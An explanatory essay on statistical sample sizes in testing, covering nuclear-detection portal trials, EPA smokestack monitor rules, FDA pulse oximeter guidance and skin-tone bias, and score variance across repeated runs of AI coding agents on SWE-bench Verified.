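The detection office planned the new tests for April to September 2008 and this time kept the manufacturers out of the test runs. No company staff were at the Nevada site on the day GAO's auditors visited. The office also made no practice runs with the threat objects used in the formal tests. Those uranium and plutonium objects had not appeared in any earlier test or calibration, according to *Testing and Analyses of the ASP and PVT/RIID Systems*, a chapter of a National Academies review that Congress had requested. Customs officers operated the handheld identifiers and followed their normal procedure as closely as the site allowed. GAO concluded that these changes made the results credible for the conditions tested.

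The harder problem was how to divide the available runs. Repeating one arrangement of source and cargo gives a precise result for that arrangement only, and the results become less precise as the same runs are spread over more arrangements.

### What the portals had to achieve

The department did not define Congress's phrase "significant increase in operational effectiveness" until late July 2008, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2009). The Nevada performance tests ended in August, so the signed definition came too late to determine how many runs the office had planned.

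The new portals had to meet four criteria for first inspections. They had to detect special nuclear material at least as well as the plastic portals, and highly enriched uranium better. They had to outperform the existing system when naturally radioactive cargo masked the material, and at least match it on medical and industrial sources. They also had to send at least 80 percent fewer trucks with harmless radioactive cargo for further inspection.

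A portal had to meet all four criteria, and each one added a chance of failing by bad luck. If a portal truly met them all and the office tested each one independently with 80 percent power, the portal would pass all four only 41 percent of the time. "At least as well" is also hard to test because it sets no margin. If the old and new portals are equally good, a significance test at the 5 percent level will confirm the claim one time in 20, no matter how many runs the tester makes.

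For second inspections, the new portals had to reduce the average time to release harmless trucks and, compared with a handheld, reduce the probability of misidentifying special nuclear material "by at least a factor of two." The formula for comparing two rates shows how much the second requirement depends on the handheld's misidentification rate.

| Handheld's error rate | New portal's error rate | Runs per system to detect the fall (80 percent power) |
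|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 42 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,141 |

The row that applies depends on what counts as an error. The criterion lists "unknown" as a misidentification, but in the Nevada tests the office scored an officer's request for technical help as correct if the container held a threat. The office's director had told Congress that handhelds returned "unknown" in up to 60 percent of cases. If all of those were errors, a few dozen runs would be enough to detect a halving of the error rate. If most of them led to a call for help and counted as successes, the remaining error rate might be a few percent, and the office would need over a thousand runs per system.

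The table also understates the task, because it covers only detecting some fall in errors. Showing that errors fell by at least half is harder. If the true error rates are 20 percent for the handheld and 10 percent for the portal, the portal exactly meets the requirement, and no number of runs will reliably show that it does. To pass reliably, it has to be better than required. If its true error rate were 5 percent, a quarter of the handheld's, about 260 runs per system would give an 80 percent chance of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that errors had at least halved.

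GAO's report does not give the number of runs, but GAO's auditors judged from the test plan that there were enough to detect "relatively large differences" between the new and old equipment. The National Academies review committee called the samples small and said they limited confidence in the comparisons.

The handhelds took longer to use, so the office collected more than twice as many measurements with the new portals. The smaller number of handheld measurements limited the comparison, because extra portal measurements help only up to a point. Even if the office had known that the portal's error rate was exactly 10 percent, it would have needed about 86 handheld runs to detect a handheld error rate of 20 percent.

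### An advantage in the middle of the range

The results for first inspections were mixed. The Department of Energy had written a guideline, whose details are classified, for how much shielding to assume around nuclear material when setting the plastic portals' alarm threshold. When shielding was close to the guideline, the new portals were better than the plastic ones at detecting certain materials. With slightly less shielding, both often detected the material, and with slightly more, both had difficulty. The office did not test heavier shielding because it was beyond both systems' capabilities.

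Energy Department officials told GAO that the guideline assumed light shielding because the plastic portals could not detect those materials through anything heavier. The guideline was therefore based on the old equipment's limits rather than on what smugglers could do. It was probably close to the point where that equipment began to fail, which is where a slightly better detector has the largest advantage. A few hundred more runs at that point would have measured the advantage precisely, but would not have measured performance through the heavier shielding a smuggler could use.

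The National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011), the final report of the same review, uses invented data for a uranium source behind iron to illustrate the problem. The last column below adds the p-value from Fisher's exact test, assuming each device made the listed number of runs.

| Iron | Runs per device | New portal identifies | Handheld identifies | p-value |
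|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 cm | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 cm | 6 | 100% | 67% | 45% |
| 12 cm | 6 | 100% | 33% | 6% |
| 16 cm | 9 | 67% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 20 cm | 9 | 33% | 0% | 21% |
| 24 cm | 9 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The gap is 67 points at 16 centimeters and zero at the thinnest and thickest settings. For its cost-benefit analysis, the detection office averaged all of its runs for each source into a single percentage. In the invented data, that method gives the new portal 65 percent and the handheld 35 percent. Averaging within each thickness first gives the portal 71 percent. If the tester had made 60 runs instead of 6 at each of the two thinnest settings, the office's method would have given the portal 89 percent and the handheld 79 percent, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 10 with no change in the devices.

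The committee objected to any such average, even a properly weighted one, because it hides where the difference lies. It preferred a physical description, which for the invented data would be that the new portal does as well as the handheld does with 8 centimeters less iron.

The independent review team that studied the 2007 tests had already warned that averaging over different threat objects makes sense only if each object is weighted by how often it appears in real cargo, which nobody knows. The office's draft analysis gave plutonium a weight of zero because both systems detected it equally well. The committee pointed out that if 95 percent of smuggling attempts involved plutonium, a zero weight would discard the most relevant result and exaggerate the difference between the systems.

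Combining runs from different conditions can still be useful. Only one row of the table has a significant difference on its own, but every difference favors the new portal. If the two devices were equally good at every thickness, results this lopsided would occur less than once in 100,000 experiments. This calculation compares the devices only within each thickness, so the choice of where to make more runs cannot bias it. This is strong evidence that the new portal is better somewhere in the range. The tester can claim the same 8-centimeter advantage for other materials only by assuming that they follow the same pattern.

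### How runs in different conditions can inform each other

Military testers had faced the same shortage of runs a decade earlier. An Army test official named Dubin asked how to learn about performance in many scenarios from fewer tests than there are scenarios. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) calls this version of the problem Dubin's challenge and says it can be solved only if the scenarios have something in common that a statistical model can use.

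One way to do this is a factorial design, in which the tester varies several factors together instead of changing one at a time. Suppose there are three factors (shielding, masking and truck speed), each with two settings. The tester runs each of the eight combinations once and gives each run a numerical score. To estimate the effect of shielding, the tester compares the four runs that had it with the four that did not. The same eight runs give equally precise estimates for masking and speed. Changing one factor at a time would take 16 runs to reach the same precision, four with none of the changes and four for each factor.

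If the factors' effects simply add up, the estimate for each individual combination also improves, becoming as precise as if the tester had made two runs there instead of one. The Council also worked through a hypothetical missile test with four distances, with and without smoke or other obstructions, and one run in each of the eight conditions. Without a model, the estimate for each condition has the full variance of a single run. Assuming that distance and obstruction have separate, additive effects cuts this to 62.5 percent. Assuming as well that the miss grows linearly with distance cuts it to 47.5 percent for some conditions and 27.5 percent for others, where one run gives as precise an estimate as about 3.6 runs would without a model.

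These savings are real only if the assumptions are right. An appendix to the interim portal report, in the National Academies' *Evaluating Testing, Costs, & Benefits of ASPs*, gives an example in which they are badly wrong. A detector finds nuclear material 99 percent of the time with no obstacles, 95 percent with masking and 80 percent with shielding. If the losses added up, it would find the material 76 percent of the time with both. Statisticians usually model success rates using the logarithm of the odds, and adding the effects on that scale would predict about 43 percent. In the example, the true figure is 20 percent. Masking and shielding together reduce detection far more than their separate effects suggest, and the tester can discover this only by testing the combination.

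The detection office tested shielding and masking separately in 2008 to tell their effects apart. GAO objected that the results could not show how the portals would handle material that was both shielded and masked. A smuggler might well use both. A few runs of the combination would have been more useful than the same number added to either separate series, because a drop in the detection rate from 76 to 20 percent is easy to detect. At a 76 percent rate, 15 runs would be expected to produce 11 or 12 detections, but if both portals detected the material 20 percent of the time, the chance of seven or more would be only about 2 percent.

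The 1998 panel found that testers rarely used such methods. They reported results for single scenarios "almost always" informally, and often told the panel that their samples were too small for statistics. The National Research Council disagreed, arguing that careful statistics matter most when data are scarce. Limited resources had also led testers to accept a false alarm rate of 20 percent, with power of 80 percent. At that rate, distinguishing success rates of 80 and 90 percent takes 115 runs per system instead of 199, but false alarms are four times as common as at the usual 5 percent.

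### Models, recorded cargo and gradual deployment

Even a well-designed test cannot cover every kind of truck. Eight factors with two settings each make 256 combinations, and real cargo varies in far more than eight ways. The National Academies appendix called testing all 256 infeasible, especially since each combination requires an estimate of a probability. If every combination needed 59 straight successes to support a claim of at least 95 percent detection, the tester would have to send 15,104 trucks through each portal.

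The committee therefore recommended computer models that simulate radiation passing from the source through the cargo and into the detector. Physicists would predict what the portal should register, run a physical test and correct the model where the prediction was wrong. They would then use the model to choose the next test and repeat the process. Applying the model to other conditions still requires assumptions, but these assumptions come from known physics and testers can check them. Each run also becomes more useful, because a failed prediction reveals an error that may affect many untested conditions.

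The detection office had already used some modeling in 2008. Only one available threat object had the mass and shape given in the official guidance, so scientists calculated how much material in a standard shape would emit the same radiation as each of the other objects. In early 2010, the office paid for a five-week modeling study of the handheld identifiers. The Naval Research Laboratory and the company SCA used different computer codes and got results that agreed with each other and with the physical tests. The committee welcomed the study but complained that it left out the new portals and was not part of a larger plan.

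Another approach, called an injection study, requires less modeling of the physics. Analysts add the radiation signal recorded from a real threat object to the signal recorded from an ordinary cargo container, then check whether the portal's software finds it, so no one has to take plutonium to a port. The office had about 7,000 usable recordings from a seaport, and scientists at the national laboratories told GAO that such studies could support larger samples than physical testing.

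However, the sample is smaller than it looks, because adding one plutonium signal to recordings of 7,000 cargoes still tests only one source. Simple addition also leaves out how each cargo would have absorbed the source's radiation. The National Research Council considered such injection studies useful for testing software but no substitute for a model of the whole system.

The office decided not to finish the injection studies before certification. GAO thought it should, because delays elsewhere had left time for them and every phase of testing so far had revealed something new. The department replied that its experts considered the physical tests sufficient and that it would use the studies later to guide deployment. This plan was defensible if the conditions tested in Nevada covered the important cases, but the office had no way to show that they did.

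Both GAO and the committee also advised a gradual start. The National Research Council suggested that the department install the portals it already owned, at several sites, and improve them with experience before buying more. The department told GAO that it planned to begin at a few locations where problems would do little harm. Real traffic would test the portals for false alarms and breakdowns, but would hardly ever test whether they could detect a threat.

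The extra time matters for measuring reliability, for example. The department planned a final 21-day test at one seaport to demonstrate an average of at least 1,000 hours between equipment failures. One portal running continuously for 21 days accumulates 504 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, 504 hours without a failure shows with 95 percent confidence only that the average is at least 168 hours. Demonstrating a 1,000-hour average with the same confidence would take about 3,000 hours without a failure, which six portals would accumulate in 21 days.

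### Why the program stalled

Customs started using one company's portals on real cargo in January 2009, before that test could begin. It stopped after two weeks because the portals were sending more trucks for second inspections than the existing equipment did, whereas the criterion required a large reduction in referrals of harmless cargo. The department expected adjusting the alarm thresholds to solve the problem.

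GAO told Congress in November that the portals had raised many false alarms for certain nuclear materials when field tests resumed in July. Customs found these alarms especially disruptive because any such alarm triggers extra security measures. The tests also revealed a critical equipment failure. To reduce the false alarms, the detection office planned to make the portals less sensitive to those materials. That change would threaten the small advantage the portals had shown in Nevada, and the Nevada results would no longer describe the portals being offered.

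In February 2010, Secretary Janet Napolitano decided to seek certification for second inspections only, because the portals, as tested, did not meet the department's criteria for first inspections. The committee agreed, although it thought the office's analysis made the differences hard to quantify. It reported that the new portals were better than the existing system at detecting "moderately shielded" uranium but worse at producing the correct outcome for masked nuclear material. Because a portal had to meet every criterion, the result for masked material was enough to rule it out for first inspections, and a more precise estimate of its advantage with uranium would not have changed the decision. That May, the Congressional Research Service (2010) still described the portals as under testing.

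Cost was also an obstacle. In June 2009, GAO put the cost of the whole deployment plan at about $2 billion and questioned whether the benefits justified it. The committee later put the ten-year cost at about $1.2 million for a new portal and $600,000 for a plastic one. Faster inspections did not save enough to cover the difference, so the case for buying the new portals depended on whether they improved security.

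A cheaper alternative further weakened that case. The department already owned better identification software, developed at Sandia National Laboratories. When Sandia applied it to the handhelds' recordings from the 2008 tests, the handhelds performed much better than before, and sometimes better than the new portals. A handheld cost about $27,000 over ten years. The committee wrote that the improved handheld appeared to do at least as well as the new portals on shielded sources, but most of the differences were within the margin of uncertainty, so the tests had not established that the two were equivalent. It recommended including the improved handheld in the cost-benefit analysis but did not claim that it was the better choice. The department later cancelled the portal program.

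## Smokestack monitors and pulse oximeters: rules that fix the number of tests

The portals' testers could choose their own number of runs, because Congress had not set one. Other US regulators set the number in advance, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for instruments that measure pollution in smokestacks and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. EPA's test also counts any uncertainty in the result against the applicant. FDA's number was large enough for a rough check of a device's overall accuracy, but much too small to show whether the device worked equally well on dark and light skin.

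### A score that includes the uncertainty

A power plant's continuous emission monitor draws gas from the stack or shines light through it, and reports the concentration of a pollutant. To certify it, testers measure the same gas at the same time with a slower, trusted procedure called the reference method. Each pair of measurements is one run, and the test requires at least nine runs.

The result is a number called the relative accuracy, and lower is better. Under EPA's *Performance Specification 2* (2019), the tester takes the average difference between the monitor and the reference method, ignoring its sign, adds a confidence term and divides by the average reference measurement:

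relative accuracy = (|d̄| + t · s/√n) / reference mean

Here d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary from run to run), n is the number of runs, and t is a multiplier, taken from a standard table, that is larger when n is small. The monitor passes if its score is below a fixed limit.

Suppose the reference measurements average 100 units, and the monitor reads 5 units too high on average with a standard deviation of 9. With nine runs, t is 2.306, so the confidence term is 2.306 × 9/3, or 6.9, and the score is 11.9 percent. With four runs, t rises to 3.182 and the square root of n falls to 2, so the confidence term is 14.3 and the score is 19.3 percent. The score is higher only because four runs give a less certain estimate of the monitor's average error.

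| Runs | t | Confidence term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.182 | 14.3 | 19.3% |
| 6 | 2.571 | 9.4 | 14.4% |
| 9 | 2.306 | 6.9 | 11.9% |
| 15 | 2.145 | 5.0 | 10.0% |
| 30 | 2.045 | 3.4 | 8.4% |

An applicant therefore gains nothing by testing less. With four runs and the same scatter, even a monitor with an average error of zero would score 14 percent. If the limit were 10 percent, the monitor in the example could pass with 15 runs instead of nine, provided its average error and scatter stayed the same. More runs could never bring its score below 5 percent, because that is its average error.

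The relative accuracy test is in effect an equivalence test, with the pass limit as its margin. The average difference plus or minus the confidence term gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the monitor's true average error. The score is the distance from zero to the farther end of that interval, as a percentage of the reference mean. EPA (2016) uses the same confidence term for predictive monitors, which estimate emissions from process data such as temperatures and fuel flow.

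The test is less informative about individual readings. In the example, the average error is 5 units, but about 95 percent of single readings would be between 13 units too low and 23 too high. That is acceptable for measuring a plant's emissions over a year, since the scatter mostly averages out, but not for an alarm that must react to one reading. Nine runs in quick succession also share the same fuel and weather, and cannot show whether the monitor will drift later. For predictive monitors, EPA adds a quarterly audit against a portable analyzer or the reference method.

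### When uncertainty favors the plant

Not all of EPA's rules work this way. Under an appendix in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a rise in a plant's emissions between two performance tests counts only if it is statistically significant at 95 percent confidence. If each test has three runs, average emissions are near 100 units and the standard deviation is 9, the measured rise has to exceed about 16 units. The tests would then detect a true rise of 10 percent only about 30 percent of the time.

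With nine runs in each test, a rise of a little over 7 units would be enough to show an increase. A plant that wants to avoid a recorded increase therefore has no reason to volunteer for extra runs. Both rules use the same statistics, but one requires the applicant to show that the error is small, while the other requires someone to show that the increase is real.

A third approach is to fix the precision and let that determine the number of runs. For tests of capture efficiency, the share of a plant's fumes that its equipment collects, one option in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the 95 percent interval to extend no more than 5 percent of the average either way. This takes about 15 runs if the standard deviation is 9 percent of the average, and four if it is 3 percent. The method doesn't waste runs on a steady process, but testers can't know in advance how many runs they will need.

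### Thirty days of hourly readings

A plant owner who wants to replace the standard monitor with a different kind of system, such as one that calculates emissions from fuel and operating data, faces much heavier requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Precision criteria* requires the owner to run both systems side by side and collect paired hourly readings for at least 90 percent of 720 operating hours, or 648 pairs. Each alternative fuel with a significantly different sulfur content requires at least 24 more successive hours. The owner may not fill gaps in the record with substitute values.

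The new system then has to pass three tests. It fails the first, an F-test, if the variance of its readings is significantly larger than that of the certified monitor's readings. The correlation between the two sets of readings must be at least 0.8. A t-test checks for bias.

Each test covers a weakness in the others. A system that always reported half the true emissions would correlate perfectly with an accurate monitor, and it would pass the F-test easily because halving every reading also reduces the variance. Only the bias test would catch it. A system that reported the correct monthly average every hour would have no bias and no variance, but also no correlation with the certified monitor.

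A system passes the F-test and the bias test if the result is not statistically significant, so too little data would help the applicant. The required 648 pairs largely prevent this, because with that many the F-test rejects a system whose variance is more than about 14 percent larger than the certified monitor's. The evidence for a plant's less common fuels is much weaker, because with only 24 pairs the F-test doesn't reject a system until its variance is about twice the monitor's.

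Even with 648 pairs, the F-test doesn't isolate the new system's errors, because the variance includes real changes in the plant's emissions. Suppose emissions vary with a standard deviation of 20 units and the certified monitor's own errors have a standard deviation of 5. A new system with errors of 8 units would have a total variance only 9 percent larger and a correlation of about 0.90 with the certified monitor. It would usually pass the F-test, although its errors are 60 percent larger than the certified monitor's. At a very steady plant, two good instruments could fail the correlation test because emissions vary little compared with the instruments' errors.

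Hourly readings are also correlated, since one hour's emissions resemble the last hour's. If the correlation between successive hours is 0.8 and fades steadily after that, 648 readings provide about as much information about the average as 72 independent ones. The regulation lets the owner increase the variance to account for this when the correlation is significant. The adjustment is statistically correct but optional, and it can help the owner because a system passes if its bias is not significant. For example, if a new system reads 0.8 units too low on average over 648 readings and the differences have a standard deviation of 9, the unadjusted bias is 2.3 times its standard error, which is significant. If successive differences have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment lowers that ratio to 1.3 and the system passes.

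An owner whose system passes at some operating levels or with some fuels, but not all, may collect up to 1,440 more hours of data and repeat the tests. The repeated tests must use the entire record, so the owner cannot discard a month of poor results. A month or more of data covers far more conditions than nine runs. However, the tests compare the system with another monitor instead of the reference method, so they will not detect an error that both systems share.

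### Ten volunteers and 200 readings

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger or an earlobe and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. To test one, researchers gradually reduce the oxygen in the air that healthy volunteers breathe, take samples of their arterial blood, and compare the oximeter's reading with a laboratory measurement of each sample.

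FDA's guidance document *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended at least ten volunteers and at least 200 pairs of readings. The volunteers were to have a range of skin colors, with "at least 2 darkly pigmented subjects or 15%" of the group, whichever was larger. FDA guidance tells manufacturers what the agency expects, but it is not binding, and they may propose another method.

The main result is the root mean square error, called Arms. The tester squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. FDA gave typical limits of 3 percentage points for finger clips and 3.5 for ear clips. In a 2023 discussion paper, FDA said an Arms of 2 to 3 points generally means about 95 percent of readings in the test were within 4 to 6 points of the blood measurement.

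If the correlation between readings from the same person is 0.5, 200 readings from ten people have an effective sample size of 200/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19, and more readings from the same ten people could never raise it above 20. The actual correlation differs from device to device. FDA asked manufacturers to report the variance between people and within each person, which is enough to calculate the correlation, but did not use the correlation to set the number of volunteers.

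Averaging over all the volunteers can also hide poor accuracy in a small group. Suppose an oximeter has an Arms of 2 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and 5 points for two dark-skinned ones. The overall Arms is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 25), or 2.9 points, which is within the limit for a finger clip.

Comparing the groups directly would not have solved this, because two people are too few. Suppose people's average errors vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each person's readings vary around their own average by the same amount, which gives the correlation of 0.5. With 20 readings per person, the 95 percent interval for the difference between two dark-skinned volunteers and eight others extends about 2.8 points either way. The true difference would have to be nearly 4 points for the test to have 80 percent power. Both figures assume that the two groups vary equally. If the tester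 had to estimate the variation among dark-skinned people from those two volunteers alone, the t multiplier would be 12.7 and the interval for their average error would typically extend about 14 points either way.

### What hospital records showed

In occult hypoxemia, a patient's blood oxygen is dangerously low but the oximeter shows an acceptable reading. Hospitals often take an oximeter reading and a blood test within minutes of each other, so researchers can look for such cases in thousands of existing records.

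*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, summarizes the best-known result, which appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96 percent, the blood test found oxygen saturation below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients. Detecting a difference that large with 80 percent power takes about 168 independent patients per group.

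Other studies found smaller gaps in the same direction. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, a review of this research, reports that Henry and colleagues estimated the probability of a missed case at 6.2 percent for Black patients (95 percent interval 5.1 to 7.6) and 3.6 percent for white patients (3.4 to 3.8). *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from US veterans' hospitals, found that oximeters had a larger average error and more scatter in Black patients. It also mentions an earlier study, which included only 19 Black adults, that reported no significant difference in accuracy by race.

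Even the larger studies can have too few patients in one group. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* analyzed 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 children, but only 183 of the children were Black. The rate of missed cases per pair of readings was 9.6 percent for Black children (interval 6.3 to 14.5) and 5.8 percent for white children (4.6 to 7.3). At least one case was missed in 38 of 180 Black children and 134 of 860 white children. A simple comparison of those counts gives a p-value of about 7 percent. The difference became significant once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, the oximeter reading and the drugs supporting the child's circulation.

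The combined evidence is considerably stronger. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review by Parr and colleagues, concluded that missed cases are "likely more common" among Black patients than white patients, but found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about the effect on patients' health. Across the 207,464 patients in the review's pooled figures, Black patients were 67 percent more likely than white patients to have a missed case (interval 47 to 90 percent), according to *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a comment to FDA from the advocacy group Public Citizen.

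These studies are weaker than laboratory tests in one respect, because hospitals record race, not skin color, and patients may also differ in circulation, illness and the device used. Not every study found the gap, and *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* names one notable exception. Still, a bias that appears in so many hospitals is hard to attribute to chance, and laboratory studies have also found errors related to skin color in some oximeters, especially at low oxygen levels.

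According to Abrams, the average difference in error between Black and white patients in the pooled studies was about 1.2 points. Under the assumptions above, the ten-person test would have detected a gap of that size about one time in seven, so a manufacturer could follow the 2013 guidance and would still probably miss the problem.

### The 2025 draft

FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposes a much larger test, with at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 pairs of readings. Testers would assign each volunteer a shade on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale, and at least a quarter of the volunteers would have to fall in each of the light, medium and dark groups. Testers would also measure skin color with an instrument, so that the grouping doesn't depend only on visual judgment.

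At a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 readings from 150 people provide as much information as about 286 independent readings, 15 times as many as before. The smallest group allowed would have 38 people. Under the same assumptions, comparing two groups of that size gives an interval of about 0.7 points either way and about a 90 percent chance of detecting a gap of 1.2 points.

Previously, only the measured Arms had to be under 3 points. FDA's draft also requires the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval to be under 3. As with the smokestack monitors, a manufacturer who tests fewer people therefore needs a better result. An oximeter with no average error would need a measured Arms of about 2.8 or less with 150 volunteers, but about 2.3 or less with ten. (Correlation between readings from the same person reduces the effective sample size less for Arms than for the average error, so the 200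 readings from ten people count as about 35 independent ones.)

The comparison between skin-color groups is an equivalence test. The manufacturer must show with 95 percent confidence that the largest difference in average error between any two groups is less than 1.5 points when the true saturation is above 85 percent, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85 percent. The ten-person test could not meet the first requirement even if the measured difference were zero, because its confidence interval would extend 2.8 points either way, beyond the 1.5-point margin.

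With 38 people per group, an oximeter with a true difference of half a point between groups would pass a single comparison at the higher saturations nearly 80 percent of the time. One with a difference of 1.2 points would pass only about 15 percent of the time, even though that difference is within the margin. FDA recommends enough volunteers for at least 80 percent power on every criterion, so a manufacturer with a borderline device may need more than 150 volunteers. At low saturations, the margin is wide enough that an oximeter could read 2 or 3 points higher on dark skin than on light skin and still qualify.

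### Cost, healthy volunteers and an unfinished rule

Tests on this scale are expensive. Every volunteer needs an arterial line and a laboratory session at low oxygen, and a company may have to repeat the study for each new type of sensor. Abrams reports that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, among others, warned that stricter standards could make oximeters more expensive and therefore less available. He replied by citing the same laboratory's tests of 33 oximeters priced from $10 to $5,999. Price was not strongly related to accuracy, and several cheap oximeters did as well as expensive ones. An accurate oximeter therefore need not be expensive to make, but someone still has to pay for a 150-person study. A small manufacturer may drop the product because it can't spread that cost over millions of sensors, as a large one can.

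The same tests strengthen the case for spending the money, since 13 of the 33 products failed the 2013 accuracy standard. The figures do not separate errors related to skin color, which the draft mainly addresses, from other errors, so they point to a wider problem.

Adding volunteers also cannot show how accurate an oximeter is in hospital patients, because the volunteers are healthy adults. An oximeter matters most for patients who may be cold, in shock or short of blood flow to their fingers. Advisers to FDA said in 2022 that poor blood flow and other factors explained part of the difference between patients with dark and light skin and needed study. A test with 1,500 healthy volunteers would measure the error in healthy people very precisely, but not how much it grows in intensive care. Researchers have good reason to use healthy volunteers, because they cannot ethically lower a sick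 patient's oxygen to 70 percent, and hospital records contain few readings that low. FDA has paired the laboratory approach with studies of hospital patients in San Francisco and at Stanford, which is probably the best available combination.

Abrams proposed that labels give the average difference between people with very light and very dark skin, along with the number of people and readings used to calculate it. That would be more informative than saying the device performs "comparably", though a confidence interval would save readers from having to calculate the uncertainty themselves. Public summaries of approved devices do not always include such details. AONL's *FDA releases guidance to improve pulse oximeter accuracy*, from an organization of nursing leaders, cites a research letter that found "low but improving uptake" of reporting on the diversity of test participants.

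The draft is not yet in force, so the recommendation of ten volunteers stands until FDA finalizes the new guidance. The Federal Register (2025) notice stated that the draft was not for implementation, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only as "under construction", outside both of the agency's priority lists. On 2 October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the guidance had become a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning that FDA will publish it if resources permit.

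Some manufacturers already report results by skin color. In July 2026, Philips (2026) announced FDA clearance of a new finger sensor. It reported an Arms of 1.6 points and a difference in accuracy of less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin groups at saturations of 85 to 100 percent. This is good evidence that the sensor works about equally well on both groups if each had dozens of people, but a difference that small could easily be luck if the dark skin group had only two.

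## Coding agents on SWE-bench Verified: how much a score moves when nothing changes

No regulator sets the number of runs for tests of AI coding agents, and most researchers do only one run. A coding agent is a language model combined with a scaffold (or harness), the software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of such agents, has 500 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a software repository and a real GitHub issue, and automated tests check whether the agent's changes resolve the issue. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

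OpenAI has since judged the benchmark flawed and dropped it. The flaws make the score a questionable measure of programming skill, but researchers can still use the benchmark to measure how much a score changes when the same agent repeats the test.

### Ten runs of the same agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, making 60,000 attempts. Here a run is one pass through the whole benchmark, scored as a percentage, and an attempt is one try at one task.

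Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word). At higher temperatures, the model picks less likely tokens more often. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so in theory identical runs give identical results. The table shows five of the 12 configurations.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest and highest of ten runs |
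|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8% and 65.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% and 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% and 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% and 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% and 25.2% |

For each of the 12, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. This gap would grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the noise. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If a developer reruns an unchanged agent with a standard deviation of 1.5, the new score will be at least 2 points higher than the old one about one time in six.

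Much of this noise comes from tasks that an agent solves only sometimes. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9 percent of tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. It would therefore succeed on some attempts and fail on others for about 37 percent of tasks.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the noise for any combination of model and scaffold. It did change the agent's ability in one case, where DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent scored 11 points lower. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise within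 questions but triples the variance between them, which rerunning the same questions cannot reduce.

### Why identical runs diverge

A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, so one different token changes the probabilities of everything after it. In an agent, the effect spreads further because a different sentence can lead to a different command, which returns different information from the repository. Even at temperature 0, small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. The rounding depends on factors such as how the server groups requests, which the tester usually doesn't control.

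Runs diverged almost at once. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. That delay is slight compared with the length of an attempt.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one case in detail. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. One example can't show that the wording caused the failure, but it shows that a trivial difference can precede opposite results. The researchers expect results on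 longer tasks to vary more for this reason, although their experiment did not compare tasks of different lengths.

### How many runs a two-point gain needs

To find out whether one agent beats another on the same 500 tasks, they used a version of the usual sample-size formula for scores instead of successes:

n = 2 · [(1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ]²

where n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the agents. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2 points, the bracket comes to 2.1, its square is 4.41, and doubling that gives 8.8. Each agent therefore needs 9 runs for 80 percent power. For 95 percent power, 1.64 replaces 0.84, and the answer is 15. A 1-point gain needs 36 runs per agent at 80 percent power, and a 10-point gain needs only one.

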